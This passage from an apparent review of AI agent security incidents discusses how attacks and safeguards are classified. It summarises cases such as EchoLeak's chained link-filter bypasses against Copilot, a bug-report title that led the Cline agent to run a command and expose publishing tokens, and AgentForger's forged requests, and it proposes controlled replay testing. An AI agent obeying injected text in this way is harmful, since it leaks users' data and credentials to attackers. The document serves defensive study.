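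Assigning one class to each attack simplifies the totals but hides the combinations that the counterfactual test reveals. EchoLeak would presumably count as prompt injection, and its faulty link filter would not be counted. The Cline attack doesn't fit a single pair either, since the title took effect immediately but the replaced files had no effect until the next nightly build.

The two people who coded the sources often disagreed about what counted as an attack. One recorded 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct records (45%) were on both lists. They recorded 412 and 218 safeguards, with 172 in common. For 159 attacks that both recorded and classified, they chose the same class 79% of the time. The kappa score, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

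That is a good result for the classes, but it leaves out every attack that only one coder recorded. In one case, a backdoor took effect when the agent used a tool, and one coder called it a tool attack while the other called it a backdoor. A resolver settled such differences by going back to the sources, and in this case chose the backdoor because it caused the harm and the tool was only where the harm appeared. Different coders could reasonably have reached a total other than 284.

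Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common or how serious attacks are in practice. The collection mixes real-world attacks with laboratory demonstrations and theoretical descriptions, and one paper can contribute several attacks. A class may be large simply because researchers find it easy to test.

Their figures on safeguards are more useful, because they show what researchers have neglected.

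| Purpose of safeguard | Number |
|---|---|
| Prevent an attack | 247 |
| Detect one | 141 |
| Contain the damage | 48 |
| Correct what the attacker changed | 14 |
| Recover afterwards | 2 |

The sources link a safeguard to a particular attack in 660 cases, but they report a direct test in only 278. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A strong rating means the safeguard dealt with the attack's main mechanism and left the attack little chance of success under the test's assumptions. Some safeguards in the other 382 cases may also work well, but the sources don't show whether they do.

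The shortage of work on correction and recovery is worrying given the Cline case. After Cline had fixed the original vulnerability, the intruder was still able to publish the release because of a mistake in replacing credentials, which the review lists as a correction and recovery measure.

### Why disclosures favour a single cause

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, with targets ranging from Anthropic's browser extension to an agent's memory. The headline attributes all four attacks to the same flaw. A headline has room for only one cause, but the researchers who discover attacks and the vendors also have reasons to simplify.

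Many of those who discover attacks also sell defenses. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim Labs' guardrails against scope violations, a category the article itself introduces. A vivid phrase also spreads more easily than a list of failures. In SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, described AgentForger as "a forged insider". The phrase conveys the danger well, but an engineer couldn't learn from it that a web page submitted text without confirmation.

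The system for reporting flaws may add to the problem. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe a chain of several bypasses, but it has a single CVE number. A vendor needs something specific to fix, and once the attack stops working, the vendor has little reason to publish the other weaknesses.

The technical accounts are usually better than their titles. Zenity names two causes, Ravia describes each bypass, and Khan recommends several changes to Cline's set-up. Ravia also makes a fair case for narrow labels. Distinguishing stack overflows from other memory errors let programmers build a protection designed for them, and other labels are useful in the same way if they point to a particular repair.

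Some accounts differ only in which link in the chain they report, as the code scanners do in MITRE's example. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving those strangers shell access. Khan puts more weight on the publishing tokens and on Cline's failure to answer his reports, while LWN, in its headline, blames the title of a bug report.

### How to identify causes better

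A controlled replay would provide stronger evidence than a written account. Investigators would rebuild the product with the same model version, prompts, settings and permissions, and run the attack many times to measure how often it succeeds. They would then repeat the test with only one failure repaired at a time. A repair that brings the success rate to zero has probably removed a root cause.

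A repair that depends on a model needs many test runs, because an attack that still succeeds occasionally can fail every time in a short test. A repair in ordinary code, such as a complete link filter, may need fewer runs because reading the code can show whether it works.

Investigators should also start from a version in which every safeguard works and remove one at a time, to see whether the product depends on a single safeguard. In a repaired Copilot, for example, removing the injection classifier might make no difference because the link filter would still stop the data from leaving. But the classifier could matter if the filter failed. Four safeguards give only 16 combinations of working and missing, so investigators could test them all.

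The replay should also adapt to defenses, as Aim Labs' researchers did. When Copilot removed ordinary links, they wrote them another way. When the browser blocked images from their own site, they found a route through SharePoint. That route required the employee to accept an invitation, so they found another through Teams. A replay with a fixed email would have overstated the effectiveness of any repair that blocked only one of these routes.

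Khan's experiment in a copy of Cline's repository came close to the first stage of such a replay, because it showed that the model would run the command. He didn't report runs with the shell removed or with the release job's storage kept separate. Those results are easy to predict, but a test of how often the model obeyed when the title had a correct role label would have been useful.

To replay an attack accurately, investigators need the exact prompts and tool calls, the verdict and version of each safeguard, every change to permissions or approval settings, the credential behind each action, and all outgoing requests. In the AgentForger case, the most useful log entry would have shown whether the employee typed the request or a link supplied it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* includes logging among the controls for administrators, but a log that recorded only the user's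 name would make the forged request look genuine.

In the Cline case, a separate token for each job would have helped show which job had leaked its token. The company also needed to keep a copy of the evidence where the intruder couldn't delete it. Bargury recovered the bug report because an independent archive had saved it, but the scripts were gone.
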